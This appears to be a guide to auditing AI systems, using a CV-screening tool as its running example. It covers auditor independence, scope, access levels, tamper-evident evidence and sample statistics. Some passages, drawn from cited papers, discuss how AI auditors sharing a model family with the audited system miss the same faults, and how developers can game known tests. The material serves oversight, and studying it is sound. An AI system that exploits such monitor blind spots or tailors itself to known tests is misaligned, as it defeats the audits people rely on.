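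If auditors don't coordinate, a board that receives separate reports from compliance, internal audit and an outside firm may get tired of reading them and still miss a gap in what they cover. Schuett therefore recommends shared terms and, where appropriate, joint reports. For the CV tool, one list showing who has tested which version, on whose data, would probably be more useful than a third report.

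Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. That figure does not measure how many could test a scoring model themselves, so an employer should check whether its own department can do so before relying on it for more than a review of procedures.

### Auditors' qualifications and the UK roadmap

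Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee competence, because there is no generally recognised qualification for AI auditors. The UK government has been trying to create one. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but describes the quality of their services as unclear. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance existed at the time, but their worth was hard to judge, and none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

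Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. All auditors need to know about risks, regulation and the sector, and those in technical roles also need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because relevant courses are expensive and often have little practical use. An audit of the CV tool would probably need a small team to analyse the scores, apply national discrimination law and recognise a good warehouse applicant, since few people can do all of these.

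The government considered three ways to raise standards:

- Certify or register individual auditors who have shown that they have the right skills.
- Certify particular methods, such as a procedure for bias audits.
- Accredit assurance firms.

The UK government chose to begin with individual auditors because it judged that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from the other two options. Certifying a method too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to change the method as practice improves. Registering people avoids some of these problems, but it also requires agreement on what a competent auditor should know.

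The UK government set up a group in June 2026 to do the preparatory work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS, a professional body for people in computing, leads it. Other members include UKAS, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium has an initial term of one year.

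The consortium's first-year products, listed in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and requirements for auditors' access to information. The access requirements matter because many assurance firms struggle to get the data they need from clients. The consortium also has to design a registration process, and BCS considers a professional register likely. Even if the consortium keeps to its timetable, buyers will have to judge auditors for themselves well into 2027. A British register would have no special status under the AI Act.

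There is already demand for assurance, although the qualifications are not yet available. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* reports that investors require evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. techUK is a technology trade association that takes part in the consortium. A buyer can ask which named people will do the work and what similar systems they have tested. An earlier report, with the client's name removed if necessary, would be better evidence than a list of certificates.

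### What accreditation adds to an outside auditor's word

Accreditation gives a buyer a reason to trust an auditor it has never dealt with. A forty-person software company could hardly investigate a certifier's staff, procedures and conflicts of interest itself, but it can look up the certifier's accreditation.

An accreditation covers only the activities it lists. A firm's accreditation to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not show that it can test whether a CV-screening tool marks down older applicants. The buyer should therefore ask for the exact scope of the accreditation and check whether it covers the work the audit requires.

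An accreditation body approves an auditor but does not repeat each of its audits. Accreditation does not broaden a narrow audit, and the client usually still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the AI Act, a member state must also designate an accredited organisation before it becomes a notified body.

In 2025, firms could get accreditation for only a little AI work, and the UK government found that relevant standards were few and narrow. UKAS has since reported progress on accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for those certifiers. A buyer who wants a CV tool's scores tested may still find no body accredited for that specific work. A capable tester without accreditation is then a better choice than an accredited certifier of management systems, at least if the aim is to find faults in the tool.

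### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose the CV provider's own tests miss 40% of the faults in its tool, and an outside auditor of equal skill also misses 40%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 16% of the faults. But the auditor may use the provider's data and a similar checklist, and some faults are hard for anyone to find, so the share that both miss is likely to be higher than 16%.

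Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the formula for this. If one reviewer misses a fault with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the chance that both reviewers would miss a fault if their misses were independent, and the second adds the effect of their tendency to miss the same faults. When both have the same miss rate p, the formula becomes p² + r·p(1 − p), which is 0.16 + 0.24r for p = 0.4. The table applies this to a tool with 100 faults, of which the first reviewer misses 40 on average.

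| Correlation r | Chance that both miss a fault | Faults the second reviewer finds among the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 37.6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 |

A less skilled auditor can be just as useful if they look at the tool differently. If the provider misses 40% of faults, an auditor who misses 70% independently of the provider leaves 28% undetected (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28). An auditor who misses only 40%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the provider's, leaves the same share undetected. The CV provider might gain more from someone who has spent years hiring warehouse staff than from another machine-learning engineer.

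Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula from survey statistics, in which n reviewers with a correlation of r between each pair count as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers count as about 1.7, and no number of reviewers can count as more than two. This figure measures how much information the reviewers' average judgement carries, not the chance that all five miss the same fault.

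The paper is about AI auditors that share components with the system they examine, so applying it to human reviewers is an analogy. The formula holds for any two reviewers, but nobody knows the right value of r for the CV provider and a human auditor. Two studies that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite give some reason to doubt that it is zero. In the older one, people independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. In the other, nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes, but they were rating text, so the result may not carry over to audits.

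### Who controls the auditor, and what the auditor and the system share

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence instead of declaring it. One grade describes who controls the auditor, and another describes the technical components that an AI auditor shares with the system it audits, such as the underlying model or connected tools.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the system share |
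|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but with different model versions |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | No component that learned from data, and a separate route to the records |

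They add a third grade for the evidence, based on who could have altered it, and the lowest of the three becomes the grade for the whole audit. If a company will not disclose its components, the audit can score at most 1 for that part. This seems sensible because, if a vendor says nothing about its model, the buyer has no reason to assume that the auditor uses a different one.

The paper equates internal control under Article 43 with grade 1 for control, and assessment by a notified body with grade 3. Both grades seem too high. Annex VI allows the engineer who wrote the documentation to examine it too, which is closer to grade 0. Most biometrics providers that need a notified body can choose which one to use and have to pay it, which fits grade 2 better, even though the law gives the body rights of access. The paper is right, however, that Article 43 does not address shared components.

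Their headline figure of 5.9% needs more caution. It comes from a calculation in which an internal audit team checks an AI purchase-checking agent using a second agent from the same model family. The figure is the share of faults leaving a trace in the logs that the team and the second agent together find and report. The calculation assumes that 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause in common with the system and that the team reports 60% of what the agent finds. Within the ranges the authors consider plausible, the result runs from 2.0% to 15.7%. They did not measure any real agent, and they left out faults that the human auditors might find themselves.

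A comparison within the same quantitative model is more useful for choosing an auditor. An outside firm that uses the system's own model family detects 8.9% in the worst case, while an internal team with different technology and tamper-evident records detects 51.6%. These figures also depend on assumed values. But hiring an outside firm plausibly achieves little if it uses the same model family as the system, and a buyer can check for that before signing.

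### Signs of a poor choice

An auditor who advised on the system has a stake in its design. The firm that helped the CV provider decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores to accept is unlikely to report later that the limit was wrong. Gomez and colleagues warn about outsourced auditors who also sell consultancy or software, and about employees who audit controls they recently helped to design, for whom they suggest a cooling-off period. Payment for the audit itself can also affect what an auditor reports. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately after several changes, including that factories no longer chose or paid them.

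It is also a bad sign if the audited team wrote the scope. The CV provider's engineers might in good faith propose the current version of the tool, last year's test data and a comparison of men and women. The auditor would then repeat their choices and probably miss what they had missed. The board or the employer should approve the scope, and the auditor should be free to add tests.

The third warning sign is an audit tool that runs on the same model as the system it audits. In a webinar poll by the research firm Gartner (2026), 93% of audit leaders reported some use of AI and 60% of audit functions lacked a formal strategy for it, though people who attend a webinar on the subject may not be typical. A buyer should still assume that an auditor uses AI until told otherwise, and should ask which model and version it uses.

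Suppose the CV tool uses a language model to score applicants, and the auditor asks the same model whether the low scores were fair. If the model undervalues foreign qualifications, it will probably rate the low scores as fair for the same reason. The auditor can avoid this problem by running pairs of CVs that differ only in where the applicant studied through the tool, because comparing their scores takes only simple arithmetic. This will reveal only the differences the auditor thought to test, so someone still has to read a sample of the rejected CVs.

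## How to set the scope so that blind spots come to light

An audit's scope sets out which systems, places and period the auditor will examine, and against which criteria. Even a good auditor can miss a serious fault if the client sets the wrong scope. A useful scope directs the auditor to the client's blind spots, meaning the risks and faults that its own procedures are unlikely to reveal.

The AI Act offers little help in setting a scope. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, the Act hardly explains where in a system an audit should take place, who should take part or what they should evaluate.

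### Turning "audit our AI" into questions

Suppose the large employer that uses the CV-screening tool asks an auditor to "audit our AI". The auditor could test the tool for bias, check the security of a chatbot or read the company's AI policy, and any of these would satisfy the request. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, which draws on the accounting firm KPMG's audit approach, recommends starting with what the audit should achieve. The auditor then decides which qualities matter, such as fairness or reliability, and which controls (checks and safeguards) should secure them, and chooses the tests last.

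The employer might want to decide whether to renew its contract for the tool. It could then replace the question "Is the tool fair?" with "Does the tool rank qualified applicants with foreign qualifications as high as other qualified applicants?" Before seeing any results, the employer should also set a criterion, in this case the largest difference it will accept. If no possible result would count as a failure, the question is still too vague.

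*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) distinguishes between compliance audits and risk audits. A compliance audit checks a system or organisation against a set rule, while in a risk audit the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. Rules give clear answers, but they only cover problems that somebody anticipated. The paper argues that compliance audits alone are unlikely to be enough for language models, partly because standards were still emerging. The argument is still fair for the CV tool, since most of the standards for high-risk systems are missing. The auditor can start with open questions and turn the most worrying answers into questions with criteria.

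### Governance, model and application

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing in three layers. A governance audit examines an organisation's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility. A model audit tests a language model before anyone adapts it to a particular product. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether its purpose is lawful, whether it suits the model's known limits and how it affects people.

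The table applies the layers to CV screening.

| Layer | What it can reveal that the others cannot | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Nobody was responsible for checking the tool before a new site started using it | Whether the scores are accurate | Staff, internal documents and development records |
| Model | The underlying language model misreads foreign job titles, whatever product uses it | Whether the resulting harm is unlawful in a particular job and country | The model and its training data |
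| Application | This employer's recruiters never see some of its best warehouse applicants | Causes that lie in the training data or in management | Often only inputs, outputs and user instructions |

The audit of each layer should use the findings from the others. If a model audit shows that the model misreads Polish job titles, the application auditor can check how many Polish CVs the employer receives, and the governance auditor can ask who was warned about the problem and what they did about it.

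The paper sets out a plan for companies that develop language models, based on earlier research rather than a trial. It recommends compulsory governance and model audits for those companies, and more selective use of application audits. The employer should reverse these priorities, because it can examine its own recruiters and managers much more easily than it can examine the language model.

A tool can also fail because of how its parts fit together. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes this point and treats the interaction between people and AI as a subject for audit in its own right. For the CV tool, that interaction includes the screen where recruiters see the ranking and the time they have to look at it.

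### Systems missing from the inventory

The auditor should start with the employer's inventory of AI systems, because every later check will probably miss a system that isn't listed. Purchase orders, expense claims, software licences and sign-in records can all reveal missing systems. So can suppliers' release notes, since an update can add an AI feature to software the employer already owns. For example, the auditor might find recruiters paying for a chatbot with a company card and pasting CVs into it for a summary.

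Governments have had trouble with such inventories. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed 20 federal agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a senator asked the Small Business Administration why it had not reported certain uses of AI, even though the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect loan fraud.

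The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). Only 5% of them appeared in the public Algorithm Register, although many were still experimental. It got these figures by asking the organisations for their inventories, and it interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth. The study left out staff's ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT (NL Times, 2024). An employer that only asks its departments what they use is likely to miss such use too.

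### Wrong classifications and unexpected uses

Next, the auditor should re-check a sample of the systems marked "not high-risk". The Dutch auditors found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, and a private employer or its suppliers may have one too. The auditor should choose the sample, favouring tools that affect decisions about people, and look at what each tool does before reading the reasons for its classification.

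The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest several questions for a tool whose intended purpose falls under Annex III:

- Does the tool score, rank or label information as more or less useful? If so, it does more than a narrow procedural task.
- Does it recommend or evaluate something in a specific case? Then it is not merely preparatory.
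- Does it work with other tools to influence a decision? The draft treats such a combination as one system, even if some parts would be exempt on their own.
- Does it use personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics? That is profiling, which rules out an exemption.

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the draft covers freelancers and platform workers as well as ordinary employees, so the auditor should ask about tools that managers use to choose contractors. The personnel department may never have seen these tools. Once the duty to register exempted systems applies, the auditor can ask a supplier that claims an exemption to show its entry in the EU database.

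Even a correctly classified tool may have acquired new uses. The auditor should read the provider's instructions, then sit with recruiters at several sites and ask them to show how they fill a vacancy, because people who are asked to describe their work often describe the official procedure. The instructions might be to consider everyone who meets the minimum requirements, while recruiters at a busy site have set a filter that hides every candidate who scores below 60.

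Managers might also be using the CV tool's scores to decide on promotions, a purpose the provider never tested it for. A new use can also change the employer's legal duties, because under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system not classed as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

### Complaints and safeguards

A risk register lists the risks a company has identified, who is responsible for each and what they are doing about it. Before opening it, the auditor should read a year's complaints, helpdesk requests and incident reports and group them by what went wrong. Any group without a matching entry in the register is a likely blind spot. For example, an employer's register might have an entry for sex discrimination but none for applicants whose foreign certificates disappeared during the upload.

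A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a tool has no problems, because applicants who do not know that it gave them a low score can hardly complain about it.

The auditor should then choose a few measures from the register and check whether they work in practice. Compact separates the design of a control from its operation, and the auditor needs to test both. Suppose one measure is that recruiters read 20 low-ranked CVs every month to look for good applicants. If the tool ranks 2,500 applications a month, 20 may be too few to reveal much, which would be a design fault. To test the operation, the auditor picks four months and asks which CVs the recruiters read, what they concluded and what changed as a result.

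Missing records are hard to interpret because staff may have done a check without recording it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. The auditor can look for evidence of the check in emails or calendar entries, but should not count it as done on someone's word alone.

Simple requests can expose serious gaps. In an earlier audit of nine Dutch government algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six failed basic requirements and that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Asking the employer for a current list of users would test this more directly than reading its access policy.

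### Whether recruiters overrule the tool when it is wrong

The share of decisions in which recruiters overrule the tool is not enough to show whether they improve the results. For example, two teams might each handle 1,000 applications, of which the tool misjudges 100, and each overrule it 50 times, an override rate of 5%. If the first team overrules the tool only when it is wrong, 50 errors remain. If the second team overrules it at random, it corrects about 5 errors but reverses about 45 correct judgements, which leaves about 140 errors, more than if it had never intervened.

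The auditor therefore needs a separate judgement of when the tool was wrong:

1. Draw a sample of applications from the whole ranking, including the bottom.
2. Remove the scores, and ask two experienced recruiters who did not handle the vacancy to judge each applicant against the job description.
3. Pick out the applicants whom both consider worth interviewing but the tool ranked low.
4. Check how many of them the original recruiters interviewed.

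The two reviewers may share the tool's preferences, so a warehouse manager could replace one of them. The auditor should also ask the original recruiters why they left errors uncorrected. More training won't help much if they knew a ranking was poor but had only four minutes to fill the interview list.

A spreadsheet comparing results by team is enough for this analysis, and the employer should be careful about using AI for it. The Commission's draft describes a system that looks for deviations from past recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The draft treats this as profiling of the recruiters, so the system cannot be exempt.

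### Interviewing applicants

Applicants may know about problems that are missing from the employer's records. They can explain what happened to their certificates when they used the upload form, what the employer told them about the tool, and what happened when they asked for a review. The auditor should speak to rejected applicants and people who abandoned their applications, as well as to new employees. Organisations that advise jobseekers may recognise a pattern that one applicant could not see.

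The auditor cannot tell from these interviews how common a problem is, but can use them to choose what to test. If three people mention years spent caring for a relative, the auditor can give the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they show such a career gap.

Some tests need sensitive data, such as information about ethnic origin or health. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the AI Act's legal basis for using such data to deployers of high-risk systems. It applies only in exceptional cases, where the data is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and safeguards are in place. The employer should settle any use of such data with its data protection officer before the audit begins.

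### The Carnegie Mellon framework

An auditor can take some questions from the assurance framework that Kim and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University instead of designing them all from scratch. Its four parts cover a system from the first idea to monitoring in use.

The responsibility matrix has a row for each of six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. It has a column for each stage of the system's life, and the auditor records how much responsibility each group had at each stage. An interview protocol then provides questions for each group, such as what its members were responsible for and which tools or processes they used.

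The maturity matrix describes good and bad practice on 41 topics. The auditor rates each topic twice, once for the process and once for its outcome, on a scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". For example, a team could have an excellent monitoring plan but no working monitoring system. The auditor bases the process ratings on interviews and the outcome ratings on data, code, models and documents.

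The report template turns these 82 ratings into one of four grades for each stage and for the whole system. The lowest grade means the auditor did not have enough access to judge. A single "Lagging" rating lowers the whole system to the second-lowest grade, so a buyer has to read the individual ratings to tell an isolated fault from general neglect.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a private firm had already retired. They interviewed four of the people involved with it, revised the framework, and then interviewed seven people about the second system, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance that was still in testing. They also presented the framework to six experts and interviewed them about it.

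The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the models would probably have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence the project was technically feasible. A designer called it "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what the teams knew, and the agency's tool had passed through three versions of its team.

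Most of the experts considered the framework comprehensive and expected professionals to find it usable. One said several times that it was too high-level. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

This is early evidence. The researchers tested their own framework, recruited experts partly through their professional network, and received funding from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC. They did not compare the framework with an ordinary audit or follow up to see whether either organisation improved. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from the two systems, so the trials did not really test the outcome half of the maturity matrix. On a strict reading of the framework's rules, both systems would have received the lowest grade for inadequate access.

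They also did not interview anyone from the affected communities. A user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The CV employer could borrow the responsibility matrix and the staff questions, but it should write much plainer questions for applicants.

### A one-page scope for the employer

The employer's scope could begin with the following terms:

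- Systems: the CV tool in the version now in use, and any other software that influences who gets an interview.
- Period and places: the past twelve months, at head office and two warehouses.
- Access: rankings, interview lists, complaints, purchasing and IT records, and interviews with recruiters, managers and applicants.
- Not examined: the provider's training data and development process.
- Approval: the board's audit committee, after comments from recruitment staff.

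The limits in the table are examples, and the employer would have to choose its own.

| Question | Criterion | Finding that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the employer know which AI tools influence who gets an interview, and has it checked their classification? | The inventory lists every such tool found in purchasing and IT records, and each classification fits what the tool does | A tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants is missing, or the inventory wrongly marks it "not high-risk" |
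| Does the tool rank qualified warehouse applicants with foreign qualifications as high as other qualified applicants? | The shares reaching the part of the list that recruiters normally read differ by at most five percentage points | A larger gap, in a sample big enough to make chance an unlikely explanation |
| Do recruiters follow the instructions and correct the tool's errors? | Every site follows the provider's instructions, and recruiters interview at least half of the qualified applicants whom the tool ranked too low | A site hides applicants contrary to the instructions, or recruiters interview fewer than half |
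| Do complaints and safeguards lead to corrections? | The risk register covers every repeated complaint, and staff completed the monthly CV check at least eleven times and acted on what they found | A repeated complaint has no entry, staff missed two or more checks, or nobody acted on a problem they found |

The first and last questions concern governance, and the third concerns the tool's use. The second requires testing the scores from outside, because the employer has no access to the model. Before work starts, the employer should also decide how it will respond to each failure, for example by requiring a retest before it renews the contract.

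### How a narrow scope can produce a clean report

Now suppose the employer asks the auditor only whether men's and women's average scores differ by more than two points on the provider's test data. The auditor finds a difference of 0.8 points and reports that the tool meets the criterion. The report is accurate, but it does not show that one warehouse hides every applicant who scores below 60, that its recruiters paste CVs into an unapproved chatbot, or that complaints about lost certificates go to an inbox nobody reads. A board member who reads only the conclusion could easily think the employer has its recruitment AI under control.

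*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls governance the primary failure mode in real incidents. It argues that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check their fairness before launch, not because bias is impossible to fix. The taxonomy comes from an auditing organisation, which draws on experience of audits but also has an interest in broad ones. Its view still fits the CV example, where better management could have prevented all three problems without any change to the model.

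An audit that looks only at governance can be just as misleading. Gomez and colleagues, writing about developers of the most capable models, warn that governance audits can become disconnected from technical reality. The employer could have a complete risk register and careful minutes while its tool kept ranking good warehouse applicants near the bottom.

### The argument against a broad scope

A broad scope can make an audit shallow. If the employer pays for 20 eight-hour days, an auditor who fills in all 82 ratings of the Carnegie Mellon framework has less than two hours for each, including interviews and writing. That is enough time to read a policy but hardly enough to find out whether anyone follows it, so the audit may look thorough and still rest mostly on what staff said.

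With only four questions, the auditor could spend four days looking broadly for problems and four days on each question. The first search should be quick and unselective, covering the records, a few complaints and a day with recruiters. If the auditor finds a worse problem than those covered by the draft scope, the employer should replace one of the questions.

The worst fault may still lie outside the four questions. The report should therefore state which parts of the system the auditor examined, over what period, and what they left out or could not see, so that readers don't assume an unexamined area is free of faults. A company that has never listed its AI systems may do better to spend the whole first audit on the inventory and classifications, because it does not yet know enough to choose what to test in depth.

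## What evidence an audit needs and how long its findings hold

An audit's scope determines which questions the auditor will answer. The strength of those answers depends on what the provider and the employer let the auditor see, who could have altered the records, and how many cases the auditor tests. Even a well-supported finding describes one version of a system, used on particular people over a particular period, so it eventually goes out of date.

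### What each level of access can support

Outside auditors of leading AI systems have mostly had black-box access, meaning that they send the system inputs and look at its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was an early argument that auditors need more. It contrasts black-box access with white-box access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how a company developed and uses the model. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.

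The table applies these ideas to the CV-screening tool. Scores and past applications have their own row because the employer can often supply them even if the provider will not give access to the model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit CVs that differ in one detail and compare their ranks | Rare faults that no test CV triggers, and the cause of any fault |
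| Scores and past data | See how large a difference in rank really is, and how the tool treated last year's applicants | Applicants unlike last year's, and causes that lie in the training |
| Internals | Search systematically for inputs that make the tool fail, and check what information its calculations contain | The reasons for the engineers' choices, and what recruiters do with the ranking |
| Development records and staff | Learn who labelled the training examples, what the provider tested and which problems it knew about | Whether the tool behaves as the records describe, unless the auditor also tests it |

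*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because outputs are direct evidence about the system, whatever its design. But the number of possible CVs is practically unlimited, and the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Queries can reveal a fault, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can show that the system has none. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can fix the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw, so the auditor should not send the provider the test CVs in advance.

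The same tests are more informative when the auditor has scores, because a ranking alone doesn't show how far apart applicants are. If an applicant falls from 48th to 61st when the auditor changes only the university, the drop looks serious, but the two scores may differ by only a tenth of a point because many applicants have similar scores.

An auditor with access to the tool's internals can calculate which small changes to an input would shift the output most, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also look for information that the tool should not be using. If a separate program cannot work out applicants' sex from the tool's internal calculations, that is better evidence that the tool ignores sex than a test on a few hundred matched pairs of CVs, although the program may have been too weak to find the signal. If the program does find the signal, the auditor still has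 to show that it affects the scores. A provider of a CV-screening tool that rents its language model from another company may be unable to offer this access.

Development records help the auditor decide what to test. If head-office recruiters labelled all the training examples, warehouse CVs are an obvious choice. Verma and colleagues distinguish explainable systems from auditable ones. An opaque model can still be auditable if the company has kept its data, logs and documentation in a form others can follow.

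### Whether past outcomes are enough

Some practitioners think Casper and colleagues ask for too much. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional algorithm auditor, argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, not why. Finding the cause is the job of whoever repairs the system, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. The author uses all the historical data available to see how the system treated real people, rather than relying on invented inputs.

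The two sides are partly talking about different things. Years of real outcomes provide much more evidence than the query access alone that Casper and colleagues criticise, and they belong in the second row of the table above. They may well be an employer's best evidence of whether the tool put last year's applicants with foreign qualifications at a disadvantage. They are less useful for predicting what the next version will do, or for finding a fault that affects one applicant in five thousand. Past outcomes also depend on factors other than the tool. If applicants with foreign qualifications mostly applied for the most competitive jobs, fewer of them would have got interviews under any system.

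Compact takes a position between the two. In its example of a fictional loan-scoring app, the auditor cannot see inside the model but tests its outputs statistically and separately examines how the company manages its data, model changes and human review. This approach seems the right default for the CV tool. Access to the model's internals becomes worth arguing over when the output tests reveal a problem nobody can explain.

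### Arranging deeper access safely

A provider may refuse deeper access because it fears leaks of trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk. The auditor can send an analysis to the provider's server, which runs it on the model and returns only the results. The provider can also give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing the tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Auditors can also work on the provider's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do, under a contract with confidentiality terms.

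*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access to a model and information about it. They range from queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. The paper's safeguards include accounts that close automatically, permissions limited to what each auditor needs, and a log of every file an auditor opens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests giving auditors monitored company laptops and access to incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs.

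Access also includes enough time to do the work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In that time, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, and they cannot rerun a test that went wrong. These proposals draw on existing literature and expert discussions, not on a trial comparing audits at different levels of access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure arrangements can provide it, but also a gap between possible arrangements and those in use.

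### How far to trust the records

Even an auditor with full access may be reading altered records. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an evidence grade to address this problem. Its lower levels cover accounts and logs that the audited party controls. Its higher levels depend on a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone edits the file, the code no longer matches it.

| Grade | Type of evidence | Example for the CV tool | What could still go unnoticed |
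|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account | A summary, written by the tool, of how it treated applicants | Any error or invention |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | An export of scores from the provider's server | The provider or its hosting company rewrites old entries |
| 2 | Signed records whose fingerprints an outsider holds | Every night, a third party receives a fingerprint of the day's rankings | The provider invents entries before sending the fingerprint |
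| 3 | Records made in protected hardware that proves which code ran | Rankings signed by the secure part of a server | An attacker defeats the hardware's own protection |

An audit's evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record on which the conclusion depends. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require logs to be protected against tampering, so a compliant log may reach only grade 1. Even grade 3 evidence shows only which code ran and can't establish whether the code was any good.

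The scheme is meant for AI agents that act without a person approving each step. Its designers think a system that scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional model audit. Protected hardware would be excessive for the CV tool, but the employer can get much of the benefit cheaply by saving its own copy of each ranking on the day it arrives. The provider cannot alter that copy later, but the employer could, so it is weaker evidence about the employer's own recruiters.

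An authentic record may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its program might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the program's limit. The fingerprint of a page cut short is genuine, but it covers only the part that was read.

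The same could happen with the CV tool. If the employer receives 30,000 applications a year and the export, sorted from highest score to lowest, stops at 10,000 rows, the auditor gets an unaltered file that leaves out everyone the tool ranked low. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of whether the reading finished, which cases it was meant to cover, and what it excludes and why. Without that statement, a record supports conclusions only about the part it contains. Comparing the number of rows with the employer's own count of applications would quickly reveal this fault.

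### What 300 tests without a failure show

Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the upload form loses an applicant's certificates. They draw 300 of the past year's applications at random, upload each one again, and find that every certificate arrives.

If the form really failed at a rate p, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

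(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an auditor runs 300 tests and finds no failures, they can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1% or more would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. For any number of tests n without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests.

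If an employer receives 30,000 applications a year and certificates disappear from 1% of them, 300 people are affected. A clean result does not rule out a number just below 300.

The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real use. If a tenth of applicants photograph their certificates with a phone, the sample will contain about 30 such uploads, and 30 tests without a failure only put the failure rate for phone users below about 9.5%. If the auditor had used the provider's own tidy PDF files, the result would give no information about the failure rate for phone users. The tests also need to be independent, so ten slightly different versions of each of 30 CVs do not count as 300 tests.

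An auditor who finds no losses in 300 randomly chosen applications from last year can report that result and add that the loss rate for similar applications is probably below 1%. The sample does not justify claiming that the form works for everyone, or that it will still work after the provider replaces it.

### What a five-point gap between two groups shows

Suppose the tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 30 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths guideline used in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, so the tool does not meet the guideline.

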